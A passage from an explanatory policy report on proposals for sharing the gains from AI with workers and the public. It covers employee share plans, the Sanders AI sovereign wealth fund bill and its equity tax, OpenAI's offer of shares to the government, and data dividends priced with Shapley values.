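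The most detailed recent plan for compulsory transfers is in the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which the committee's minority staff wrote for Senator Sanders. Its headline estimate, that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, is based on an OpenAI model's ratings of how far machines could do each task, but the ownership proposals don't depend on that number. As in Sanders's 2020 campaign plan, large businesses would have to distribute at least 20% of their stock over ten years, through Democratic Employee Ownership Funds, and workers would make up at least 45% of the board. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would also receive "a substantial severance in the form of equity". Congress would put at least $10 billion into a loan programme to help workers buy their companies, and would fully fund the Labor Department's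 Employee Ownership Initiative.

Only the severance would depend on automation, much like the clause on automated jobs in the campaign plan. The staff report does not define a large business or substantial severance, or explain how workers would prove that AI caused their dismissal. As with a levy on dismissals, a business could avoid paying severance by not replacing people who leave. Shares in a private company would be of little use to a dismissed worker unless the company had to buy them back.

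Republicans have supported the voluntary version, in which owners decide whether to sell to their employees. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, the HELP Committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, called the ESOP model "pro-worker, pro-family, and pro-business". Moriarty backs a bipartisan bill, the American Ownership and Resilience Act, which would help finance such sales.

### Whether employee-owned firms perform better

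Shares may do little to motivate an individual worker. If 100 workers share 20% of a firm equally and one of them earns it an extra $1,000 by working harder, that worker receives $2. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because each worker can benefit from everyone else's effort while making little of their own. Kruse replies that workers watch one another. In a study of more than 40,000 workers, those with company stock or other group incentives were more likely to say they would act if a colleague was not working well.

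The main test is a meta-analysis. *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) combined the results of 102 samples covering 56,984 firms. It included broad stock ownership and stock option plans but left out plans only for executives. The average correlation between employee ownership and performance was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.05, so the relationship is probably real. But it is very small, since a correlation of 0.04 accounts for less than 0.2% of the differences in performance between firms.

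O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that a firm with $1 million in profit could gain $40,000 from employee ownership, but this wrongly treats a correlation as a percentage of profit. The dollar value depends on how widely profits vary between firms. They also report that employee-owned firms scored 35% higher than others in simple comparisons, but advise caution because the figure doesn't adjust for other differences, such as firm size.

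The correlation was 0.02 in American samples and 0.06 elsewhere. In the 37 samples that recorded how much of the firm employees owned, a larger stake did not predict better performance. This is some evidence against the idea that a 20% transfer would raise productivity more than a 3% one.

Most of the studies compared firms at a single time, so successful firms may have been more likely to offer shares. In 23 samples, researchers compared firms before and after they adopted a plan, and the correlation was 0.06, not significantly different from the correlation in the other samples. Kruse points to laboratory experiments in which people worked more productively in groups that functioned as employee-owned firms, but he accepts that nobody has run a true field experiment on employee ownership.

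This evidence gives some reassurance that employee ownership does not damage firms. It is less informative about compulsory transfers, because most of these firms chose their plans, presumably when they expected the plans to help. It may also apply poorly to firms that use advanced AI. Supporters attribute the benefit to workers' extra effort and cooperation, which matter less to a firm's results once software does most of the work.

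### Jobs and savings in the same firm

Workers who own shares in their employer can lose their job and their savings at the same time. Kruse mainly replies that companies usually give the shares on top of normal pay, so workers have not sacrificed other savings to get them. Moriarty adds that companies with employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) are more likely to offer a second, diversified retirement plan than other companies are to offer any plan at all. Employee-owned firms also tend to survive longer, although this may be because stable firms are more likely to adopt these plans.

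Harry Markowitz, who won the Nobel Prize in Economics for his theory of how to spread investments, calculated that the best share of company stock in a worker's savings was 8.66%, and thought that up to 15% would not be imprudent. Five-sixths of American families that own employer stock hold less than 15%, according to Kruse. The Center for American Progress' *Mitigating Risk to Maximize the Benefits of Employee Ownership* recommends capping company stock at 15% of a 401(k), the usual American workplace savings account. It also recommends letting workers in some ESOPs diversify early, including those who had to accept lower pay or benefits. In 2006, Congress strengthened workers' right to sell employer stock but exempted most stand-alone ESOPs, according to NCEO's *Federal Legislation on Employee Ownership*.

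The 15% limit makes employee ownership safer but reduces how much of a wage the shares can replace. At a 5% return, a worker would need $1 million in capital to replace a $50,000 salary. If only 15% of that could be in the employer's stock, those shares would provide $7,500 a year. The remaining $42,500 would have to come from other investments.

Automation changes the risk of employee ownership in two ways. If a firm profits from replacing its own workers, their shares gain value as they lose their jobs, which partly insures them against the lost wages. But if a competitor uses AI to take the firm's customers, the workers lose both their jobs and the value of their shares, so owning shares makes their losses worse.

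### People who leave

ESOPs work best for people who stay. Suppose the 100-person firm brings in its machines four years after the trust takes out its ten-year loan. By then the trust has allocated 40% of its shares, or about $8,000 per worker at the original price. If the firm dismisses 40 of the 100 participants, US pension law would normally entitle them to their full accounts, even if they had not finished vesting. But the workers who remain will receive the other 60% of the shares over the next six years, along with any increase in value that the machines bring.

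The dismissed workers may lose more because of timing. If the company buys back their shares at a valuation made before it automated, they receive nothing for the future savings. They may also have to wait for their money, since ESOPs follow different payout schedules from 401(k) plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Employee Stock Ownership Plans (ESOPs)*.

Severance in shares is the most direct answer, because it goes to the people who lose their jobs and gives them part of the later profits from the machines. The grant would have to be large, since giving each of the 40 workers $15,000 a year would take half the firm's gain from automation. It would still not help young people the firm would have hired if it had not bought the machines.

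### Workers outside the firms that profit

Freeman's own example shows the limits of sharing ownership within a firm. A university replaces a lecturer with a video course made by another company. Universities do not have shares, but if they did, owning some might give the lecturer part of the university's savings. To share in the video's success, the lecturer would need rights over the course or shares in the company that made it. Many other workers, including public-sector teachers and nurses, also have employers with no shares to give.

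Payouts from worker shares would also vary widely between private companies. According to the Senate HELP Committee's staff, Meta made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024 and Walmart made $19.4 billion. Meta had about 74,000 employees and Walmart had about 2.1 million. If each company paid out all its profit and its workers owned 20%, a Walmart employee would receive about $1,850 a year, while a Meta employee, who already earns far more, would receive about $169,000.

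Blasi says campaigners should stop insisting on majority ownership, because a 3% ESOP at ExxonMobil could give its average employee several hundred thousand dollars. This is a good argument for asking large companies for small stakes, but it works because such companies have few workers relative to their value. AI could make this more common by shifting more profit to companies that employ hardly anyone.

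Supporters accept that employee ownership can't reach everyone. Freeman (2018), in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, adds public investment funds to the other routes to ownership he had already accepted. Blasi would extend share plans to part-time workers, contractors and suppliers, and create public AI funds for people outside these companies. An essay in The New Republic objects that a dividend cheque can't replace the identity people get from work, and argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them. But shares would also give former employees mainly a cheque, unless they came with some say over how the company used its machines.

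## Giving the public a share through a sovereign wealth fund

A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns on behalf of its public, could also pay the people whom employee share plans leave out. Norway and Alaska funded theirs with oil revenue, and supporters of an AI fund argue that AI also draws on something that belongs to everyone.

Bernie Sanders made this argument in the opening findings of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which he introduced in the Senate on June 18. The findings call AI "a public resource" and trace its value to generations of books, songs, computer code, research and conversation. A summary of the bill quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who similarly credited the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity". Taxpayers contribute too, because federal tax rules subsidise companies' research spending.

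The fact that AI companies build on earlier work supports some public claim on them, but it doesn't show how large the claim should be. Drug companies also build on public research, and publishers on older books, yet nobody asks them for half their shares.

### Taking shares instead of cash

The tax in Sanders's bill comes from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), they propose an equity tax, which a company pays in its own shares instead of cash. Each AI company would issue new shares once and give them to the public. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah (2026) describes the proposal mainly as a way to cover the costs of mass layoffs, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz also want the public to have a say in board decisions.

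They give several reasons for preferring shares to a tax on profits. Young technology companies often report losses for years while their share prices soar, so a profit tax collects nothing from them during those years. Companies can also move profits abroad, but issuing new shares reduces every owner's stake, wherever the owner lives. Sanders made the same point on June 1, when he said he would tax "something that is far more valuable" than profits, according to Thomson Reuters.

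A share price is an estimate of future profits, so a profit tax would eventually reach most of the same gains as public share ownership if the company earned those profits and reported them at home. The 21% corporate tax already works much like a 21% nonvoting stake. If a fund also held half the shares, the public would receive 21 cents of each dollar of profit as tax and have a claim on half of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of 60.5 cents.

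Like a tax on AI sales, shares in AI companies do not capture the gain that goes to firms using the software. In the insurer example, a fund that owned half the software company would be entitled to at most half of the $3 million licence fee, and the insurer would owe it nothing. A wider tax could cover the insurer. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention a 2% equity tax on every company listed on a US exchange, which they say would raise a trillion dollars for reparations.

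### How dilution works

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion and has 1 billion shares, so each share is worth $100. It issues another 1 billion shares and gives them to the fund. The fund now owns half of the 2 billion shares. The company received no money for the new shares, so it is still worth $100 billion and each share is worth $50. An investor who owned 10% of the company now owns 5%, a reduction economists call dilution.

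If a company has N shares and issues M new ones to the fund, the fund owns M / (N + M) of the company.

| New shares for every 100 existing ones | The fund's stake | Value of an old $100 share |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5% | $95 |
| 25 | 20% | $80 |
| 50 | 33.3% | $66.67 |
| 100 | 50% | $50 |

A "50% tax" on shares could mean that the fund ends up with half of the company, or that the company issues half as many new shares as it already has, which would give the fund only a third. The bill specifies the first meaning by requiring the Treasury to hold 50% immediately after the company pays. For companies worth $14 trillion together, the fund would receive $7 trillion under the first meaning and about $4.7 trillion under the second.

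### What the Sanders bill requires

The bill applies to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots or large AI models. A model counts if its developer used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year. Because the test is based on sales, a company that loses money would still owe the tax. The full tax applies once sales pass $200 million, so a company with $201 million in AI sales would owe half of its equity, while one with $199 million would owe nothing. Owners could not avoid the tax by splitting up a business, because the bill adds together the sales of related companies.

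A company that runs AI alongside other businesses, as Google and Meta do, would have 90 days to separate them, which is very little time to divide data centres that serve both. The two sides could not share directors or enter joint ventures. No firm in another line of business could hold the AI company either, and the text does not define how large a stake counts as holding it. This matters to investors such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

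A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Sanders's Senate office promises a bipartisan list of nominees in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Under the bill, though, the Senate majority leader would draw up four of the seven lists and the Speaker of the House the other three. They would consult senior members of the minority party on five of the lists, and no party could hold more than four seats.

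The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allow. These directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the other owners. Companies would hand over shares of every class, including any that give founders extra votes, so the fund would hold half the votes as well as half the value. It could then block a shareholder proposal but not pass one alone.

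Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but later share issues would trigger it again. For every new share a company gave to an investor or employee, it would owe another to the fund. If the $100 billion company raised $1 billion from new investors, it would be worth $101 billion. The fund would own half, or $50.5 billion, and the new investors would need shares worth the $1 billion they put in. The earlier private owners would keep $49.5 billion, half a billion less than before. They would gain only if the company turned the $1 billion into something worth more than $2 billion. Borrowing would not trigger the tax, so companies would have a strong reason to take on debt instead.

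### From $7 trillion to $1,000 a person

The bill sets the fund's yearly payout at 5% of its market value, minus running costs. Sanders's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion but does not explain how it reached that figure. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 each for about 340 million people, which matches the "more than $1,000" that the office advertises.

The payment would be $1,029 a year, despite the monthly figure in the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Paying $1,000 a month at the same payout rate would require a fund of nearly $82 trillion. The yearly payment would replace less than 2% of the income of a claims handler who lost a $60,000 salary. If Congress spent the whole payout on cheques, nothing would be left for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

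Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and some of them are ordinary savers. If AI shares are spread among Americans like other shares, the richest tenth of households would bear 84% of the loss. People in the other nine-tenths would each lose an average of about $3,700 in shares. At a 5% return, those shares would have earned them about $180 a year, so most would still be much better off overall.

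It is less certain that the cash would arrive. The bill only authorises the 5%, and Congress would have to vote to spend it. Payouts cannot require the fund to sell shares, so the obvious source of cash is dividends. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would also have to pay their private owners $350 billion. The total of $700 billion is about 11 times Meta's 2024 profit.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could borrow against its shares. They also say it could regularly sell some of them without weakening its influence over companies, but this works only if the sales are small. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, a 50% stake would fall to 30% in ten years.

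Although the government would not have paid for the shares, the fund would bear half of any fall in AI companies' value, and if share prices halved, so would the payment. Sanders's office, however, says that the companies would bear the losses instead of the government.

### OpenAI's offer and the Trump administration

According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would pool donated shares from AI companies and pass the benefits to citizens. Anthropic has also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

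In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares. The Free Press Journal put the range at 1% to 5% and said the terms were not final. The Decoder described the talks as "conceptual" and said the plan might need an act of Congress. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. At the payout rate in Sanders's bill, it would pay each American about $6 a year. If Anthropic also donated 5%, at its June valuation of $965 billion, the payment would rise to about $13. OpenAI wanted all the leading American developers to contribute, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would.

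Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. President Trump took it up publicly in June 2026. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump, who had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred equity to cash payouts. The shares might go into Trump accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

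In late August, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) wrote in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". The agreement is limited, since Sanders wants the public to have ten times the stake Altman has offered, with voting rights, and wants the law to require it.

### Share listings and the new Congress

While politicians debated public stakes, the companies prepared to sell shares on the stock market. Anthropic filed for a listing in early June and OpenAI followed about a week later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by September Anthropic was heading for a listing before the end of the year at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, while OpenAI might wait until 2027. Half of Anthropic would have been worth about $480 billion in June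 and as much as $1 trillion three months later, so estimates of the value of a public fund's holdings can quickly go out of date.

A stock market listing makes an equity tax easier to run because the market prices the shares every day, but it may make the tax harder to pass. Dilution mostly hurts founders, staff and professional investors before a listing, but afterwards it also hurts pension savers, who are likely to complain to Congress.

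Roll Call (2026) judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The Congress elected in November's midterms convenes in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his.

### Charging machines for what they produce

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Social Automation Fund meant to tie a company's contribution to the number of people it replaces, which neither Sanders nor Altman would do. Every AI agent or robot above a certain size would have a digital record of its owner, location, tasks and output. The owner would owe the tax, so the law would not have to treat a machine as a person.

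A ledger would then divide the value of a firm's output between people, AI, robots, data and ordinary capital. In one example, a delivery company cuts its staff from 100 to 30 and brings in 40 AI dispatchers and 50 delivery robots. It produces $1 million of value a month, and the ledger credits 25% to AI and 30% to robots, a total of $550,000. After $50,000 of allowable costs is deducted, the taxable amount is $500,000.

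The tax rate starts at 12%. It rises by 5.6 percentage points because the company replaced so many people, and falls by 3 points for retraining workers and 2 for making deliveries safer. At the resulting rate of 12.6%, the company pays $63,000 a month, or $900 for each job it cut. The government uses $25,200 to lower payroll taxes on the remaining staff and puts $37,800 into the fund.

The formula would also lower a firm's rate if the firm gave shares to a broad group of employees, although Syed and colleagues do not say by how much. Firms that receive major research grants, public computing power or government contracts would also give the fund 1% to 5% of their equity.

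The scheme depends on dividing credit for work that people and machines do together. One suggested method is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each input adds across every order in which the inputs could join. Suppose a courier working alone produces $400 a day, a robot alone produces $200, and the two together produce $1,000. The courier adds $400 when joining first and $800 when joining second, so the courier is credited with the average, $600, and the robot with the remaining $400.

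If the robot could produce nothing alone, the courier's share would rise to $700 and the robot's would fall to $300. The taxable amount would then depend on what the robot could do by itself, which the company may never have tested, and a disagreement about that could reduce it by a quarter. Tax inspectors would face such disputes over millions of tasks, against firms that know their own operations far better. Syed and colleagues expect firms to pass off replacement as assistance, and want automatic audits to catch them. They report that simulations favour their scheme, but don't say by how much.

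### Whether an equity tax is legal

Shareholders would almost certainly sue over a compulsory transfer of shares to the fund. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair market value when it takes private property for public use, but not when it collects a tax. If judges decided that the transfer was a taking, the government would have to pay owners roughly what the fund had gained.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer with *Leonard v. Earle*, a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster businesses paid in shells, which the state used to rebuild oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay. The case shows that a government can collect a tax in something other than money, but it concerned a state tax, and oyster shells are largely interchangeable. Under the legal test that Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe, a levy is a tax if it collects interchangeable things such as money,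 and a taking if it seizes a specific asset. They think listed shares are close enough to cash, but accept that no court has tested this. A tax paid in private company shares would be harder to defend, because those shares can't readily be swapped for others.

They also reply that the government would not seize anyone's existing shares. But the owner in the dilution example keeps every share and still loses half of what the shares were worth, and a court might consider that loss more important.

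A separate rule requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. A state with 3% of Americans would have to supply 3% of the tax, even if hardly anyone there owned AI shares, which would make an equity tax unworkable. The bill calls its levy an excise tax on AI activity, and excise taxes are exempt from the rule. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say it is far from certain how widely the rule applies. But they also write that the tax would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect, and opponents could quote that against them.

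### Valuing the shares

Under an equity tax, officials can collect half of a private company's shares by counting them, without working out what the company is worth. They would need that valuation to collect 2% of the company's value in cash, which is a common problem with taxes on wealth.

The problem comes back when the fund pays out, because the payout depends on market value. For companies without a listed price, the Treasury could use the latest sale of shares, an appraisal or another reasonable method. A few optimistic investors could raise the payout by paying a high price for a small stake, without making the company any richer.

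Separating AI from other businesses also lets companies shift profit away from the fund. Before the split, a technology company could sign a ten-year contract for its AI arm to supply its search engine at cost, so that the profit would appear in the search business. The same shareholders would own both halves at first, and they would rather earn money in the half they did not have to share with the fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that companies could shift value in ways like this if the public held shares in a separate AI entity.

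### The effect on investment

A surprise tax on existing shares cannot undo investments that people have already made. But founders of new companies would know that the fund would take half their business once sales passed $200 million. Suppose a start-up needs $600 million and has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $10 billion. Its expected value is $1 billion without the tax and $500 million with it, so investors would no longer put up the money.

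Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that dilution would discourage some investment and that public directors might delay some products. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the harms of AI and expect the boom to continue despite the tax. But they were discussing a tax that would not give the public a controlling stake. Their confidence is much less convincing for a 50% tax that applies again whenever a company issues shares.

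In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that Silicon Valley companies differ greatly from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds, such as oil, because engineers can move to another country. The bill would still treat a company as American if it moved its headquarters abroad but kept most of its shareholders, or kept its managers and a significant part of its business in the United States. The tax would be harder to enforce against a rival founded abroad.

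The fund would also depend almost entirely on one industry. As with employee shares, this could partly protect people against losses from automation, but not if AI companies compete so hard that the gains go to customers such as the insurer. OpenAI's fund would hold "diversified, long-term assets", according to INDmoney's *OpenAI IPO vs Anthropic IPO*, so it would be better protected against that outcome.

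Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have a reason to make sure these companies never failed. The bill bars the commission from using the fund's money to rescue a company, but Congress could still use other money, and voters who relied on the dividend might want Congress to do so.

Competition could also suffer. American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, points out that government directors would sit on the boards of rival companies and pursue the same goals at each. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but a regulator would struggle to distinguish coordination from seven commissioners voting the same way at every company.

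### Voluntary or compulsory transfers

Donated shares avoid the constitutional dispute, because a gift is not a taking. They also discourage investment less, since no company has to give more than it wants to. But relying on voluntary gifts limits the size of the fund. A company that donates 5% of its shares makes its own shareholders poorer while its rivals donate nothing, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to donate first.

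Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary route a form of corruption, with AI companies bribing the president to hold off regulation. They expect it to produce shares without votes, or contracts that a later administration could cancel without asking the public. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. The timing doesn't prove a bargain, particularly as the talks had already lasted more than a year. But directors who give away up to $42.6 billion of their shareholders' property normally expect something in return. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

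Even an honest gift of shares would create a conflict of interest. Axios observed that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of the company's models. A compulsory stake would create the same conflict on a larger scale. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. Sanders's bill would at least require the commission to publish its votes every quarter.

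Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that companies should prefer a law to private deals with the White House. They cite the government directives that forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline, and say a statute would protect companies from such sudden demands. But the bill contains no such protection against other agencies. The compulsory stake would also cost OpenAI's owners $426 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, ten times the largest donation OpenAI has discussed.

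## Paying people for the data that trained the machines

Supporters of data dividends would pay people for what they contributed, whereas a public fund would pay a novelist whose books trained an AI model the same as someone who has never written anything. The term "data dividend" has no agreed definition but generally means giving people a share of the profits from a technology that their data helped to train, according to *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019).

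In the insurer example, the software probably learned from thousands of old claims that handlers had settled. Their employers paid them to settle the claims, but nobody paid them for the use of those claims to train a replacement.

### Labour, property or a flat payment

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier suggested paying people for their online contributions. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl developed the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018). Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argue in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that companies usually treat data as capital they created by observing people, and propose treating it at least partly as labour. Someone who corrects a chatbot's answers would then earn something like a wage, and would have a reason to correct them well. In a Brookings Institution article, Lanier and Weyl hope that such work could provide income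 and meaning if many traditional jobs disappear.

A wage normally ends the worker's claim, though, so a bricklayer gets no share of the rent from a finished house. Property gives a stronger claim, because an owner can refuse to sell or can charge again for each new use. In *AI and Captured Capital*, the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa (2025) draws on John Locke's theory that people own what their labour creates. She accepts that this theory would require valuing each person's labour, and that most intellectual property scholars oppose ownership of personal data.

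A flat dividend pays everyone the same amount, which avoids the problem of working out what each person's data is worth. But its supporters can then no longer argue that people are being paid for their individual contributions, and must rely instead on the argument for a public fund, which is that AI draws on common knowledge.

### What one person's data is worth

An obvious way to price someone's data is to train the model without it and measure how much worse the model becomes. Researchers call this drop in performance the leave-one-out value. If V(D) is the performance of a model trained on the whole dataset D, person i's data is worth V(D) − V(D without i).

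Removing one person's data from a large dataset tends to make little difference to the model, as *DU-Shapley* (2023) notes. *Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) gives the extreme case, in which the dataset contains an exact copy of someone's data. Removing the original may then change nothing, so the data is valued at zero however important it is. A company that paid each person according to the effect of removing their data might pay almost nothing for data it needed to build its model.

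Suppose a company trains claims software on the records of three handlers. Ana and Ben both handle car claims, and the software learns the same things from their records. Chloe handles flood claims. The software earns $60,000 a year if it learns from Ana, Ben or both, $30,000 if it learns only from Chloe, and $120,000 if it can handle both kinds of claim. The company loses nothing if it removes either Ana's or Ben's records, because it still has the other's. Under leave-one-out pricing, Chloe gets $60,000 and the other two get nothing, although losing both Ana's and Ben's records would cost the company $90,000.

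The Shapley value, which the last section applied to a courier and a robot, handles this better. With n contributors there are n! possible orders of joining, and person i's value is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [V(everyone before i, plus i) − V(everyone before i)].

Three people can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
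| Ana, Chloe, Ben | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | $90,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | $0 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $35,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |

The three values add up to the full $120,000, and Ana and Ben each get something. *Data Shapley* (2019) proves that, apart from a choice of scale, no other formula meets a short list of fairness conditions. One condition is that data earns nothing if it never improves the model, whatever other data it is combined with.

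The calculation quickly becomes impractical as handlers are added. To fill in this table, the company would have to train seven versions of the software, one for each combination of handlers. With 20 handlers, it would have to train more than a million. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) offers one faster way to estimate the results, but it covers only tasks with known right answers. For models that generate text or images, retraining costs far more, and researchers would also have to decide how to measure a contribution's usefulness. Vincent and colleagues tested a shortcut for estimating leave-one-out values. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.93 with the measured effects in a simple statistical model, but only 0.24 in a neural network, the kind of model closest to modern AI.

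### Why the argument leads to collective bargaining

Even a perfect formula would not make a company pay. The software company can tell Ana it already has Ben's records and tell Ben it has Ana's, so neither can hold out for more than a token sum. If they negotiate together, they can threaten to reduce the software's earnings from $120,000 to $30,000, so they could ask for up to $90,000. But they would need to include every other car claims handler whose records could replace theirs.

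Stronger individual rights don't solve this problem. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) model a market in which every creator owns their work and can easily sell it to an AI company. The company has enough buying power to pay creators less than it would take to get their best work. It also prefers representative material, so it underpays the most original creators most, an effect the researchers call the "originality penalty".

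As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all the creators together and divides the money according to what each one adds, using weights related to the Shapley value. This restores efficient incentives in their model, but only because everyone knows what each contribution is worth and the intermediary serves its members faithfully. Neither condition would hold for a real collecting society, and Dai and colleagues present the idea as a first step.

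### Worker data as a stake in automation

Ajunwa applies the argument to the workplace, where data most directly replaces the people who produced it. She calls the data that employers take from workers, knowingly or not, as part of the employment bargain "captured capital". The taking is partly coercive because someone who needs the job can hardly refuse. Her examples include emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, which developers used to train language software, and the body scans that film studios took of background actors.

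Ajunwa would treat this data as the workers' stake in the automation of their own workplace, and return part of the gains to them. Workers at each firm would elect a data council to bargain over what the firm collects and how it uses it. This comes closest to an ownership condition of all the proposals for paying people for data, because a firm would have to negotiate with its workers before it used their records to build a machine that does their jobs. But she describes a right to bargain without a veto, and doesn't specify how large the stake should be.

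Suppose the insurer had built its software from its own handlers' records, and a council had won the 200 dismissed handlers 20% of the owners' $9 million gain. They would share $1.8 million a year, or $9,000 each. Like severance in shares, the money would go only to people who lost their jobs. In the original example, however, the insurer licensed its software from another company, which may have trained it on a competitor's claims. In that case, the insurer's own handlers would have no data to bargain with, and software needs to be trained only once to replace people at every insurer.

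Employers can also object that they already own what their staff produce. American copyright law normally makes the employer the author of anything an employee writes for work. Ajunwa replies that this rule covers finished products, while data is an ingredient in production. Her reply is convincing for recordings of how someone moves or types, but weaker for emails and reports, which are finished products as well as training data.

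Her second proposal is collective licensing, modelled on a January 2024 agreement between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the voice company Replica Studios. The agreement set minimum pay for recording a digital voice and further payments based on how many lines a project used. It also let performers keep their voices out of new works. Few other workers have a union that could negotiate such a licence, particularly across borders. Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI's contractor earned as little as $1.32 an hour, and American labour law generally does not protect them.

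Under the third proposal, governments would tax companies that plan to automate, and an international fund would pay a guaranteed income to displaced workers. This would avoid having to value data, but governments would again face the difficulty of deciding which companies are automating. Ajunwa calls this the most ambitious of her ideas and expects it to struggle for support.

### What people have received so far

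California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the idea of a statewide data dividend in 2019, but no law followed. Some companies already pay people for their work. The image library Shutterstock licenses its collection to AI developers and shares the revenue with contributors through a Contributor Fund, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026). Parallel, a start-up that builds a search engine for AI agents, pays publishers and independent creators when agents use their work. It bases the payments on estimated Shapley values, according to *Compensation Design* (2026). Valuing the sources behind an answer is more practical than valuing training data, because each answer draws on a limited number of sources.

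The bankrupt Spirit Airlines agreed to sell its data to Google for $10 million to train AI. The files included payroll records, emails and Microsoft Teams messages, with some employee data going back to 1986, according to *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026). Unions dropped their objections after winning limits on the data and safeguards for removing workers' identities, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*. The reported concessions did not include a share of the $10 million for workers.

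The largest payment has gone to authors and publishers. On July 20, 2026, a federal court gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement over books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement pays about $3,000 per work, four times the usual minimum award for copyright infringement, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The court cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million, which leaves roughly $3,175 per claimed work before other expenses. Authors often have to split this with their publishers.

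The settlement compensates rightsholders for a past wrong and gives them no share of Anthropic's later revenue or profits. It pays the same amount for every work, however useful the work was for training. Rightsholders gave up only claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the books up to August 25, 2025, so they can still sue over later conduct or over what its models produce. Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released models had trained on the pirated collections.

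The same case left authors in a weak position to demand a dividend. In 2025 an earlier judge ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that its use of pirated copies was not. Under that reasoning, a company that pays $20 for a book owes the author nothing more for training on it. A second judge ruled for Meta that year even though the company had used pirated books, but said better evidence from the authors could have changed the result.

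### About $14 a person

A dividend for everyone would be small at present. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $47 billion in May 2026. Ten percent of that, $4.7 billion, would give each of the roughly 342 million US residents about $14 a year.

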